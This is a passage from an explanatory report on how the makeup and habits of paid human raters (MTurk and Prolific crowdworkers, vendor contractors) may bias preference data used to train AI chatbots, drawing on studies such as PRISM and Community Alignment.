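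The Japanese speakers relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English whenever it expressed any degree of confidence, even when it hedged. German speakers relied less on very confident answers in German than in English. Because the same people answered in both languages, differences in who signed up can't explain the result. A bilingual rater's judgements of English answers may therefore poorly predict how they would react to a translation.

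Some evidence also suggests that native speakers give lower ratings to language that sounds foreign. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), human raters scored Japanese emails by learners lower than emails by native speakers, with the largest gap in fluency. Six AI models also scored learners lower, but by a smaller margin, so replacing human raters with AI judges would not remove the penalty. The penalty probably matters little for English chatbot answers, which are rarely ungrammatical. It could matter more in languages like Hindi and Yoruba, where models still sound unnatural and a less fluent rater might not notice.

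Researchers may not need native speakers for simpler tasks. *Rethinking Annotation* (2022) tested whether language learners could label text well enough to train language models, and questioned the practice of hiring only native speakers. Learners who used a dictionary labelled text more accurately than those who used machine translation. Judging a chatbot's tone is harder than labelling a sentence, but developers could let less fluent raters use a dictionary before deciding whether to exclude them.

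## How does long experience of paid tasks change raters?

Raters already have their education, internet skill and command of English when they sign up, but other differences develop as they work. One is habituation, a change in how people respond after doing many similar paid tasks. Quotas on age, sex and ethnicity do not limit it, and the most practised raters also supply most of the ratings.

### A few people do most of the tasks

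Suppose the retired bookkeeper gets onto the platform, rates 20 pairs of answers and loses interest. Another white woman over 55 rates 1,980 pairs. Each woman counts once toward the quota, but the second provides 99% of their combined ratings.

A small share of workers did most of the work on MTurk, according to *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019), which used records from TurkPrime, now called CloudResearch. About 72% of workers had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks, and together they did 12% of the work. The 11% with more than 5,000 tasks did nearly two-thirds of it. The busiest 5.7%, about 4,800 Americans in an average year, did 42%.

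Robinson and colleagues mainly blame researchers, most of whom admit only workers with a 95% approval rating and at least 100 completed tasks. The second condition alone excludes about 35% of workers. But this seems to be only part of the explanation. By the team's own figures, 72% of workers had completed fewer than 1,000 tasks and 35% fewer than 100, so about 37% were in between. These workers could join most studies if their approval ratings were high enough, yet they did no more than 12% of the tasks. The team also mentions that experienced workers may spend more time on the site and use software to grab good tasks quickly. Both would give them an advantage even if researchers dropped their entry requirements.

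### Estimating the pool by catching people twice

Amazon didn't publish how many of MTurk's registered workers were active, so researchers estimated the number with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, explain it with a murky fish tank. On Monday you catch five fish, tag them and put them back. On Tuesday you catch four, and one has a tag. If a quarter of Tuesday's catch has tags, then probably so does a quarter of the tank, which makes 5 / (1/4) = 20 fish. In general:

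population ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

In capture-recapture estimates of the MTurk population, each worker's ID number serves as the tag. Stewart and colleagues pooled the records of seven laboratories, covering 33,408 workers and 114,460 completed sessions between January 2012 and March 2015. Using a version of the method that allows for workers joining and leaving, they estimated that an average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months, and that the seven together could reach about 11,800. Many workers took part repeatedly, and 36% had taken part in studies at more than one of the seven laboratories.

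Higher pay did not enlarge the pool, which was an estimated 8,400 workers for the lowest-paid quarter of tasks and 6,200 for the highest-paid quarter. Posting more places at once did seem to enlarge it, with estimates of 3,400 workers for the smallest batches and 11,400 for the largest. Stewart and colleagues did not vary pay or batch size experimentally, but both results make sense if very active workers find new tasks first. These workers would fill small batches before others could join, and good pay would only make them respond faster.

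The capture-recapture method assumes that everyone is equally easy to catch. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) describes a five-cent survey that was posted every 15 minutes for 28 months and that each worker could answer once every 30 days. The survey caught 2,812 workers in April 2015 and 2,828 in June, of whom 593 had also answered in April. The simple formula gives 2,812 × 2,828 / 593 = 13,410 workers. But the workers were not equally easy to catch, since far more than expected appeared only once and far more appeared very often.

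Suppose a site has 1,000 keen workers, each with a 50% chance of answering a monthly survey, and 9,000 casual workers, each with a 1% chance. About 500 keen and 90 casual workers answer each month. About 250 keen workers and one casual worker answer two months in a row, so the formula gives 590 × 590 / 251, or about 1,390 workers, when the site actually has 10,000.

When Difallah and colleagues allowed for some workers being more active than others, their estimate rose to about 178,800 workers over the whole period, of whom about 2,450 were active at any given time. A more cautious method gave a minimum of about 97,600. Robinson and colleagues directly counted 250,810 workers who had completed at least one task through TurkPrime.

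| Source | Who counts | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues | Within one laboratory's reach in three months | 7,300 |
| Difallah and colleagues | Active at any given time | 2,450 |
| Difallah and colleagues | Available at some point in 28 months | 178,800 |
| Robinson and colleagues | US workers who did a task in a given month | 15,000–30,000 |
| Robinson and colleagues | US workers who did a task in a given year | 80,000–85,000 |

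The figure of 7,300 is a severe underestimate of MTurk's membership, as Difallah and colleagues say, but it may still be a fair guide to how many people a laboratory was in effect sampling. If p is each person's chance of answering, the simple formula gives roughly (Σp)² / Σp², which is also how statisticians calculate the effective size of a weighted sample. In the invented example, a researcher has 10,000 possible participants but will mostly hear from the same 1,000.

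Many workers also left, and new ones replaced them. Stewart and colleagues estimated that half of a laboratory's pool left within seven months, while Difallah and colleagues estimated that this took 404 days across the whole site. Robinson and colleagues reported that more than half of US workers were new in each year from 2016 to 2018. Experienced workers nevertheless did most of the tasks.

These figures describe MTurk, which has since closed. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) reports that many of its workers had already moved to rival platforms, according to Krista Pawloski of Turkopticon, a group that campaigns for data workers. Someone who is new to Prolific may therefore have years of practice on MTurk.

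### Twenty people, or five, behind a dataset

The early preference datasets were even more concentrated. Kirk and colleagues report that 20 people supplied 80% of the feedback for the helpful and harmless assistant that Anthropic described in 2022. For OpenAI's WebGPT, five of the 56 contractors supplied half. Most of the projects that Kirk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 100 people.

Concentration matters because a reward model learns from comparisons, and each comparison usually counts equally, whoever made it. Suppose ten people who match the census perfectly choose between short and long answers:

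| | Raters | Comparisons each | Share of the data | Choose the short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy raters | 2 | 400 | 80% | 80% |
| Other raters | 8 | 25 | 20% | 50% |

The short answer wins 56% of the time if each person counts equally (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 50%), but 74% if each comparison counts equally (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%). In the second case, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.05 between the two kinds of answer instead of 0.24. If both busy raters happen to be men under 30, 80% of the data comes from young men, even though the quota is met exactly.

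The formula for the effective number of people also applies here, with each rater's number of comparisons in place of p. It gives 1,000² / (2 × 400² + 8 × 25²), or about 3. For tastes that affect every comparison a rater makes, such as a dislike of long answers, these ten people are equivalent to about three who contribute equally. By the same calculation, WebGPT's 56 contractors were equivalent to at most 18, and the raters for Anthropic's dataset to at most 31, regardless of how many there were. Careless mistakes matter less because they vary between comparisons and tend to average out.

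Today's vendor pools are much larger, but their members also get plenty of practice. Even if the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's platforms shared the work equally, each would have done about 2,700 exchanges in a year.

### Learning, tiredness and guessing what the client wants

Psychologists worried about experienced participants before AI developers did. In one of their standard puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and participants have to work out the price of the ball. Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. Anyone who has seen the puzzle before can get it right without thinking. Robinson and colleagues cite findings that experienced MTurk workers score higher on such puzzles than less experienced people on other platforms.

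Stewart and colleagues report that many MTurk workers said they had already taken part in common experiments. They also cite research by Chandler and colleagues in which people who repeated an experiment tended to show a smaller effect the second time. If the same happens with chatbot answers, a style that appeals to first-time users might make little impression on a rater who has already seen it in 500 answers.

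Robinson and colleagues reply that few studies have shown that prior exposure changes how MTurk workers behave. They add that most experiments give similar results on MTurk and in national samples. This evidence is reassuring about a single exposure to an experiment, but raters may do the same kind of comparison for months.

Experience is also fairly specific to the type of task. Members of opt-in panels complete many studies too, as *Online panels in social science research* points out, but rarely the kinds that psychologists run on MTurk. Someone with long experience of market research may therefore be new to comparing chatbot answers.

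Several processes can affect raters over time, and they call for different remedies. The table shows how each might affect the earlier comparison between a short answer about a deposit and a full page with headings, and how a developer could detect it.

| Process | Possible effect on the comparison | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The rater now notices a wrong legal deadline | Insert answers with known errors |
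| Fatigue | The rater stops reading the long answer halfway | Compare ratings from early and late in a shift |
| Speed | The rater judges by length and headings | Check whether quick ratings favour one format |
| Guessing what the client wants | The rater picks the long answer because reviewers seem to like detail | Collect some ratings that nobody will review |
| Departure | People who hate reading long answers quit | Compare the early ratings of those who left and those who stayed |

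Raters are particularly likely to guess what a requester wants when their pay depends on approval. Stewart and colleagues warn that workers may infer, rightly or wrongly, what researchers are looking for from the explanations they read after earlier experiments. Raters can learn what a reviewer wants from the reviewer's comments in much the same way. This is useful training if the comments correct real mistakes, but if they reflect the reviewer's taste, raters of every age and ethnic group will gradually come to share it.

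When some raters leave a project, the average rater's preferences can shift even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose 100 raters start a project. Half of them choose the longer answer 70% of the time, and the other half 30%, so the average is 50%. After six months, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second remain, and their average is (40 × 70% + 10 × 30%) / 50 = 62%. These 50 would have averaged 62% in the first week too, though the developer might mistakenly conclude that raters come to appreciate detail with practice. Replacing those who left with people of the same age, sex and ethnicity would not help for long if the newcomers left for the same reason.

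### Twenty-five raters before and after a project

Researchers need to follow the same people to see whether individuals change. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to read AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager, and to label which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, that person used. Ten raters were psychologists or communication experts, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents.

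Each rater labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 174 more over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

| | First round | Repeat round |
|---|---|---|
| Average minutes per dialogue | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Certainty (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Workload score | 50.8 | 60.6 |
| Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) | 0.319 | 0.327 |

The raters became faster and more certain, but their agreement with each other barely increased. They also found the work more demanding and more frustrating. On average, only 65% of the labels for each technique stayed the same from the first round to the second. The same people did both rounds, so these changes can't be the result of raters dropping out.

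The experts seem to have learned more, which suggests that practice helps people most when they already know what to look for. Agreement among the experts rose from 0.383 to 0.405, while agreement among the others fell slightly, from 0.290 to 0.286. The experts also listed more possible consequences of giving in to the pressure, 3.3 per dialogue, up from 2.3, while the others' average barely changed.

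Markiewicz and colleagues also tested whether the later labels were more useful for AI. They gave a language model 30 labelled dialogues as examples and compared its labels for the main set with the labels most raters had chosen. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.521 with the first-round labels and 0.536 with the later ones. Fine-tuning a smaller model gave a similar small gain.

The team takes this as a sign of better data. But the dialogues had no independently correct labels, and the same raters had labelled the main set after finishing the first round. The later labels may therefore have worked better partly because the raters had settled into shared habits, accurate or not. The raters also had a question-and-answer session after the first round, and may have remembered some of the dialogues when they saw them again.

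None of the 25 was an anonymous crowdworker, and about 230 dialogues is little experience compared with thousands of tasks. Consistency may even fall over longer periods. Markiewicz and colleagues cite earlier work on hate speech in which raters agreed less with their own previous labels as time went on.

### Raters who let AI do the rating

Raters who are tired or want to work faster can also ask a chatbot to choose for them. According to Mint, a 2023 Swiss study found that as many as 46% of MTurk workers used AI models for their tasks. That estimate dates from the early days of chatbots, so it is weak evidence of how many raters use them now.

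The practice has since spread to contractors supplied by vendors. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors had been fired for using AI to do their work. According to International Business Times Australia's account of the report, one contractor said that colleagues use AI all the time and that "tons" had been caught. Mercor, which supplied some of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid using language models and that it removes anyone who uses them.

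Nobody knows how common it is for raters to use AI to do their tasks. The evidence comes from a few anonymous workers and some internal documents, and a count of dismissals would miss everyone who hid it well. Under the guidelines, reviewers should not use AI detectors, because they are unreliable, and should look instead for signs such as repetitive phrasing, many em dashes and unusually fast work. There is no phrasing to inspect when a rater only chooses between two answers, and reviewers could mistake an honest rater's speed after long practice for a sign of AI use.

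A demographic quota does not protect against undisclosed AI use. If a woman over 55 pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, she still fills her place in the quota, but the rating is the chatbot's. Suppose 55% of human raters prefer the short answer, but 30% of the ratings secretly come from a chatbot that picks it only 20% of the time. The short answer's share falls to 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20% = 44.5%, so the long answer wins. When developers use AI judges openly, they know which ratings came from a machine and can check them against human ones.

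Some raters spoil the data without using AI. Another contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst answer. Random choices pull the result towards 50%. Deliberate reversals distort it more, but reversing one rating in ten only shrinks a split of 70 to 30 to 66 to 34. A larger risk is that one such person supplies a large part of a small dataset.

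### Where practice helps

Developers have good reason to value experienced raters, because practice can make them more accurate. This resolves the worry about habituation when a task has a correct answer that the developer can check. A rater who has read many answers about tenancy law may get better at spotting a wrong deadline, and it doesn't matter that most tenants would miss it. Practice can also help raters apply a detailed rulebook consistently, which is useful if the developer wants ratings that follow the rulebook rather than reflect the public's judgement.

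Raters may not need long experience even to be accurate. Robinson and colleagues compared ordinary MTurk samples with workers who had completed fewer than 50 tasks, and concluded that researchers could recruit the newcomers without lowering data quality. But the study used questionnaires, short experiments and attention checks, which are easier than finding a mistake in a long legal answer.

Practice does not remove the concern about experienced raters when they are asked whether they like an answer. A rater who has read 5,000 chatbot answers may be tired of cheerful openings that a first-time user finds friendly, or may be so used to bullet points that plain paragraphs look unfinished. Neither reaction is a mistake, but a developer who wants to know how the public will react needs ratings from people who have not spent months comparing answers. Robinson and colleagues suggest limiting the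 number of highly experienced workers in a study, or reserving places for people at each level of experience. For preference data, a developer would also need to limit how many comparisons each person contributes, because the experienced workers could otherwise still supply most of the data.

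## How do these differences bias ratings of helpfulness?

Researchers could test for bias directly by showing the same pairs of AI answers to a crowd matched to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and to a probability sample of the public. If 67% of the crowd and 55% of the public preferred the short answer about the deposit, the crowd's bias on that pair would be 12 points. Both groups would have to be large. Even with 1,000 people in each, chance can easily produce a 4-point difference on a single pair, so researchers would need many pairs to detect a smaller bias that is consistent across them.

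Two public projects come fairly close to measuring this bias directly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited raters on Prolific, partly with census quotas. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people and separately hired raters through a vendor for the Community Alignment dataset. Neither project used a probability sample, so we have to estimate the bias from indirect evidence.

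### Needs, knowledge and habits

Raters could differ from the public in what they want from an answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for programming help every day may like headings and bullet points that a first-time user finds cold. Raters could also be better or worse at spotting mistakes. And they could judge answers differently because they are paid to read them, don't need the answers themselves, and may already have compared hundreds of others.

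Like practice, greater knowledge can make ratings more accurate, while a difference in taste misleads the developer. The importance of who does the rating therefore depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, distinguish tasks with one observable answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document, from tasks where people must draw on their own beliefs and experience, such as identifying sexist language. Disagreement about a count means somebody has made a mistake, but when people disagree about what is sexist, the result depends on whom the researcher asked. Stricter rating rules can hide this dependence without removing it. Kraus and Kroll describe how researchers at UCLA wrote detailed definitions of television violence and achieved high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a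 crime series.

Helpfulness is a mixture of the two. Before PRISM's participants saw any answers, they marked how important various qualities were to them, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 89 for being factual, 89 for being helpful and relevant, and 87 for being well written, and most people were close to these averages. For reflecting the participant's own values, the average was 54 and opinions were spread widely. An unrepresentative pool should thus do the least damage where the main question is whether an answer is accurate and clear, and more where it touches on religion, politics or family. (People who all want facts may still disagree about which answer is factual.)

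### How PRISM collected its ratings

PRISM has 1,500 English-speaking participants living in 38 countries. All filled in a survey about themselves, and 1,396 went on to talk to chatbots in November and December 2023. The researchers asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something related to their values, and two about something controversial.

The participant typed an opening message, and up to four models, drawn at random from a set of 21, replied. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't display. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two replies at each turn. The researchers told the models to use at most 50 words, so that length would not dominate the ratings, and gave participants no definition of a good answer. They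 collected 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated replies.

Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's matched samples in the United States and the United Kingdom, but elsewhere they mostly balanced the sample by gender only. Across all countries, 59% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

### The matched samples did not quite match

The researchers later compared the two matched samples with recent census data and found discrepancies even in age, ethnicity and gender. The British sample was fairly close, but the American one had too many white and middle-aged people, and too few in a group that combined Hispanic, Indigenous and Middle Eastern Americans with everyone classed as "other".

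Besides Prolific's simplified version of the census and its reallocation of unfilled places, they blame cyberattacks that interrupted the study. Some participants lost their places, Prolific filled these with new people, and then the original participants came back. The samples grew from a planned 300 people each to 386 in the United States and 341 in the United Kingdom. (The paper's text reverses these two numbers, but its recruitment table and the participants' countries of residence support this order.)

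Kirk and colleagues then tried to select 300 people from each sample in exactly the census proportions, but this was impossible. The quota for Black women aged 18 to 24 came to 0.83 of a person, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to fill another quota. They ended up with 243 people in the British sample and 230 in the American one, with every group within about 7 percentage points of its census share. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one had too many white people.

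A developer who buys a sample of 300 should therefore expect some error on the quota traits themselves, as well as any self-selection within quota cells. The researchers suggest using larger samples and controlling for education, income and political affiliation.

### Letting a small group choose the model for everyone

PRISM's third case study tests how well a model chosen by a small or unrepresentative group suits the wider population. Kirk and colleagues drew a small group of participants at random, found the model with the highest average score in that group, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. They repeated this many times, with groups of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from the whole American sample, and with groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people or only of people aged 45 and over.

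Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that the population rated lower. Groups of 100 men also picked models that served the American sample as a whole less well than those picked by mixed groups of 100. When a single demographic group chose the model, people outside it tended to be worse off.

More surprisingly, groups of 100 white people picked models that suited the American sample as a whole better than the models mixed groups picked, but suited non-white people less well. This is probably because most of the sample was white, so an all-white group could identify the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at the overall average would have preferred the unrepresentative, all-white groups.

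When the most popular model in the American sample appeared next to three random rivals, participants rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They still preferred another model more than half of the time. Even if a perfectly representative sample correctly identified the population's favourite model, most people would still often prefer a different one.

This is good evidence that it matters who does the rating, but the groups differed on gender, ethnicity and age, which quotas already cover. If anything, the results support using quotas. They do not show what happens when a sample meets its quotas but its raters have more education or internet experience than the population. PRISM recorded education and previous use of AI, so researchers could run the same experiment with 100 graduates or 100 daily chatbot users.

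The experiment has other limits. The researchers compared existing models instead of training new ones on each group's ratings. The American sample had only about 300 people, so some differences between groups may be due to chance, although the British results were similar. Participants also wrote their own messages, so men may have chosen a different model either because they had different tastes or because they asked about different things.

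### What raters ask about

The topic of conversation affected the rankings. One small model, zephyr-7b, did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could ask about anything, while the opposite was true of claude-2. If a developer lets raters write their own prompts, a pool with unusual interests can change which model ranks highest, even if its members judge every answer as the public would.

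Kirk and colleagues found some links between who people were and what they asked. Older people talked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender. About 11% of the links they tested were significant at a level where chance alone would produce 1%. But different people's questions overlapped a lot. When the researchers grouped nearly identical opening messages, 84% of the groups came from people at least as diverse as a random draw would produce. Gaps in a pool of raters therefore probably distort the mix of questions somewhat, without removing whole subjects.

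Rankings also varied between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, palm-2 was four places lower among Americans, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa. Much of this variation may be noise, because PRISM had only 60 participants from Asia and 118 from Africa. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 from all participants, almost any of the top ten models could rank first.

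The researchers also compared PRISM with Chatbot Arena, a website whose visitors compare models for free. Of the 14 models that appeared in both, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and small open models such as zephyr-7b did better. Both groups of raters were self-selected, but in different ways, and Arena's visitors asked more about programming and other practical tasks. The comparison shows that changing the raters and their questions together can change how models rank, but not how much each contributes.

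### Long answers and skipped endings

Raters may also respond to features that have little to do with helpfulness. Kirk and colleagues used regression to estimate how a reply's score varied with its form.

| Feature of the reply | Difference in score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| 100 more characters | +2.7 |
| Contains a numbered or bulleted list | +7.2 |
| Contains a line break | −10.8 |
| Ends with a question | +2.6 |
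| Says that, as an AI, it has no opinions | −2.3 |
| Refuses to answer | −9.0 |

The estimate for lists is misleading on its own because a list normally contains line breaks, and the two estimates combine to about −3.6. Raters seem to have liked longer replies, but not when line breaks split them up.

Together, these features and one other explained only about 6% of the variation in scores. The regression also didn't control for which model wrote each reply, and better models may have written longer ones. The replies were very short too, and going from 30 words to 50 may add something useful, while going from 300 to 500 may only annoy the reader. Since the ratings are of chatbots from 2023, the preference for length may not hold for today's much longer answers.

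Raters gave lower scores to replies that disclaimed any opinion, which suggests that they slightly preferred a chatbot that takes a position. This is weak evidence about assertiveness, because saying "I have no opinion on abortion" is different from saying "I'm not sure about the deadline".

Less expert raters might be more easily swayed by length and confidence, because they have little else to judge an answer by when they can't check a fact such as a legal deadline. If so, a pool with too many graduates would understate how much the public likes long, confident and wrong answers. That bias would be useful for factual questions, since it would train the chatbot to be right more often. But the regression combined all participants, so it didn't measure whether graduates reacted differently. Practice and education may also have opposite effects, because raters who know a lot about technology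 may be overconfident about law. Researchers could test this by planting an error in the longer of two answers and comparing how often raters with different levels of education choose that answer.

Raters also don't read everything. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 native English speakers on Prolific each chose the more helpful chatbot answer in ten pairs. They had to move the mouse over blurred words to read them, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long.

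Participants reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the answer they eventually chose. They were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers. If a long answer about a deposit gives the wrong deadline in its last paragraph, many raters may never see the error and may still be impressed by the answer's length.

Blurring may have exaggerated the skipping, since reading to the end took extra effort. De Langis and colleagues didn't test how other people read, and the public may well skim chatbot answers too. But a tenant with $1,500 at stake has a reason to read to the end that a rater lacks, even if the two have the same age, education and taste. The developer would have to recruit people who have the problem, or check the facts separately, because raters in a better sample would still lack that reason.

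### Two groups of raters in Community Alignment

Zhang, Milli and their team, most of whom worked at Meta, asked two groups of people to choose between AI answers. Both groups included people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

| | Survey | Vendor raters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruited by | YouGov, a polling company | A data-labelling vendor |
| Matched on | Age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race | Age, gender and ethnicity, in a subset of 2,215 |
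| Amount of work | 20 prompts each | 26 conversations (median) |
| Prompts | 60, fixed | 1,146, fixed, plus the raters' own |

The survey had better quotas than PRISM because it also matched education and region. But YouGov's panel is opt-in, like Prolific's, so the people within each quota group are still self-selected.

Such matching can be hard in practice. Zhang and colleagues asked the vendor for raters who resembled each country's users of generative AI, not its whole population, in age, gender, education and ethnicity. The vendor could often invite the right mix of people, but not all of them completed the work, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. After a second round of recruitment aimed at the underrepresented groups, the researchers selected subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

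Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the rating software that staff had to help them by video call, and these problems often left their work late or unfinished. Meeting an age quota doesn't show whether those who finished resembled those who gave up, but they were presumably more comfortable with computers, or more patient. The vendor also required everyone to know some English, because the instructions were in English even for people who rated answers in Hindi or Italian.

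The vendor paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The effect on selection is unclear. Higher pay for graduates might have attracted too many of them, or it might only have made up for the better jobs they could get elsewhere.

The datasets don't seem to let us compare the two groups' choices to see whether the vendor's raters differed from a sample with better quotas. The researchers wrote new prompts for the vendor's raters and produced the answers in a different way. Both groups saw a default answer from the same model, Llama 3.3, next to three alternatives. In the survey, people chose the default 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India. We could calculate the same figure for the vendor's raters, but they saw different alternatives, so a difference might come from the answers and not from the people.

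Researchers could do better at little cost by showing the survey's 60 prompts and their answers, which Zhang and colleagues have published, to a matched sample on Prolific or to a vendor's raters. In each country that used a prompt, about 1,000 people judged its answers. YouGov's panel is an imperfect benchmark, but the comparison would at least show whether a sample matched on three traits gives the same results as one that also matches education and region.

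### When all the answers are alike

The survey was designed to measure values. For most prompts, two of the four answers leaned towards contrasting values, either traditional (religion, family and authority) versus secular, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. The other two were a balanced answer and the default. People's choices varied widely within every country but surprisingly little between countries.

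The researchers then asked 21 models the same questions. In English, nearly all of the models' answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, as did those of only 41% of the American participants. This figure probably makes the mismatch look worse than it is, because it leaves out every time someone chose the default, which participants in the United States did most of the time. Zhang and colleagues excluded the default because it usually leaned the same way as one of the other answers, giving that side two of the four options.

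The finding still matters for selection bias because raters can only choose among the answers they see. Someone who has lost a parent and would like a chatbot to mention their faith can't express that preference if every answer suggests time and self-care. When a model produced four answers independently, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Asking a model for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

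A developer could therefore run the direct test, find that a crowd and the public choose the same answers, and wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter who does the rating. The two groups may agree only because the answers were too similar for differences between the raters to show.

### How far the education gap could move a result

Without a direct test, we can still estimate how much a known gap could matter. In the matched Prolific sample that Tang and colleagues studied, 13% of people had no education beyond high school, compared with 38% of the public. Suppose this group differs from everyone else by 10 points in some preference. Then

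error = (share of raters − share of public) × difference in preference = (0.13 − 0.38) × 10 = −2.5 points

For example, suppose 60% of people with a high school education or less prefer the short answer about the deposit, and 50% of everyone else does. Then 0.38 × 60% + 0.62 × 50% = 53.8% of the public would prefer it, compared with 0.13 × 60% + 0.87 × 50% = 51.3% of the raters.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

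- **The less educated raters are typical of their group.** Tang and colleagues found that they were the least typical participants, at least in what they knew about technology. If the 13% on Prolific rated exactly like graduates, the raters' figure would be 50% and the error 3.8 points.
- **Everyone with some college rates alike.** Prolific also had too many graduates, at 53% compared with 30%. If the preference were 60% for the high school group, 50% for people with some college and 40% for graduates, the error would be nearly 5 points.
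- **No other trait matters.** Raters also differ from the public in internet skill, experience of paid tasks and much else.
- **The difference is 10 points.** This is only an illustration, and the error grows in proportion to it.

The same formula works for other traits that Tang and colleagues measured.

| Trait | Matched Prolific sample | Public | Error if the preference differs by 10 points | Error if it differs by 30 points |
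|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 13% | 38% | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Knows what website cookies do | 90% | 63% | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Uses Twitter | 59% | 23% | 3.6 | 10.8 |

These errors should not be added together, because the traits overlap. For example, many people who don't know what cookies do also left school at 18. The errors may also point in opposite directions. Still, the table suggests that one missing trait usually changes a result by a few points, unless the groups disagree strongly.

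An error of 2.5 points rarely changes which answer wins. In the example, both the raters and the public prefer the short answer, but the reward model learns a gap of 0.05 between the two scores instead of 0.15. The winner changes only if the public is almost evenly divided. If 52% of the public preferred the short answer, 49.5% of raters would, and the reward model would score the long answer higher.

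Small errors of this kind can matter more if they affect a general style than if they affect a single question, where an error of 2.5 points would hardly be noticeable. Suppose the public slightly prefers short answers to most questions and raters slightly prefer long ones. The developer adjusts the chatbot to produce whatever scores best, so it may end up writing long answers nearly every time, even though the raters were almost indifferent.

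### Whether ratings are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often lack the preferences a representative sample is assumed to capture. They cite decades of research showing that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion. In a 1964 study, people who were asked the same political questions at different times gave nearly random answers on some issues. People also make up preferences on the spot, and small changes in a question's wording can change those preferences.

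To look for this in AI ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had given the same reply from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and sorted them by hand. In 25 cases they saw no basis for a real preference, as when someone rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a preference on the spot. One participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. They attributed four of the other five cases to confusion or inattention, and the last to a real but unsettled view.

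The general argument is plausible, but these cases support it only weakly. The researchers selected them for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. The paper also reports on all pairs of very similar messages and replies rated by the same person in PRISM. The ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of these pairs, and by 23.7 points on average. Both figures can be right only if ratings in that 20% differed by nearly 60 points on average, so at least one is doubtful.

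Some of the 44 cases may not be repeated judgements over time either. In one, the participant wrote, "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Hardly anyone would type that twice. PRISM showed two replies from the same model at each later turn, and sometimes these must have been identical. The participant may have seen both copies at once and not rated the second one carefully.

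Kirk and colleagues compared the scores given to identical replies. When one person scored identical replies, usually to the same message, the scores typically differed by only 1 point, though the average difference was 5.8. When different people scored the same reply to the same message, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 35 points. This shows that the differences between people are much larger than the slider's imprecision, but it doesn't prove that people would give the same scores a month later.

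When a reward model learns only from comparisons, unstable scores matter less than they seem to. A rater may give a plain greeting 100 points next to three bad replies and 50 next to three better ones, without any change in what they like. If a rater in a bad mood scores every reply 30 points lower, the order stays the same.

If many ratings really are random, the randomness would shrink the selection bias as well as the signal. In the earlier example of women over 55, 67% of raters and 55% of all women in the cell preferred answer A. If 30% of the judgements in both groups were coin flips, the figures would be 61.9% and 53.5%, and the bias would fall from 12 points to 8.4. This assumes that random answers are equally common among raters and the public. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency in a separate dataset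 of harm ratings. This makes the assumption more believable, but that dataset included only raters, so it can't be used to compare them with the public.

Preferences that people form on the spot are a harder problem because they depend on what people notice at that moment, and a paid rater may notice different things from a user. The rater is following instructions, comparing two answers and perhaps trying to please a reviewer. A user, such as a tenant whose landlord won't return calls, sees only one answer and needs help with a real problem. Developers can test how stable their ratings are by showing some raters the same pair a few weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order. To learn whether users would react the same way as raters, they would have to ask people who came to the chatbot with their own questions.

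## How do these differences bias ratings of safety?

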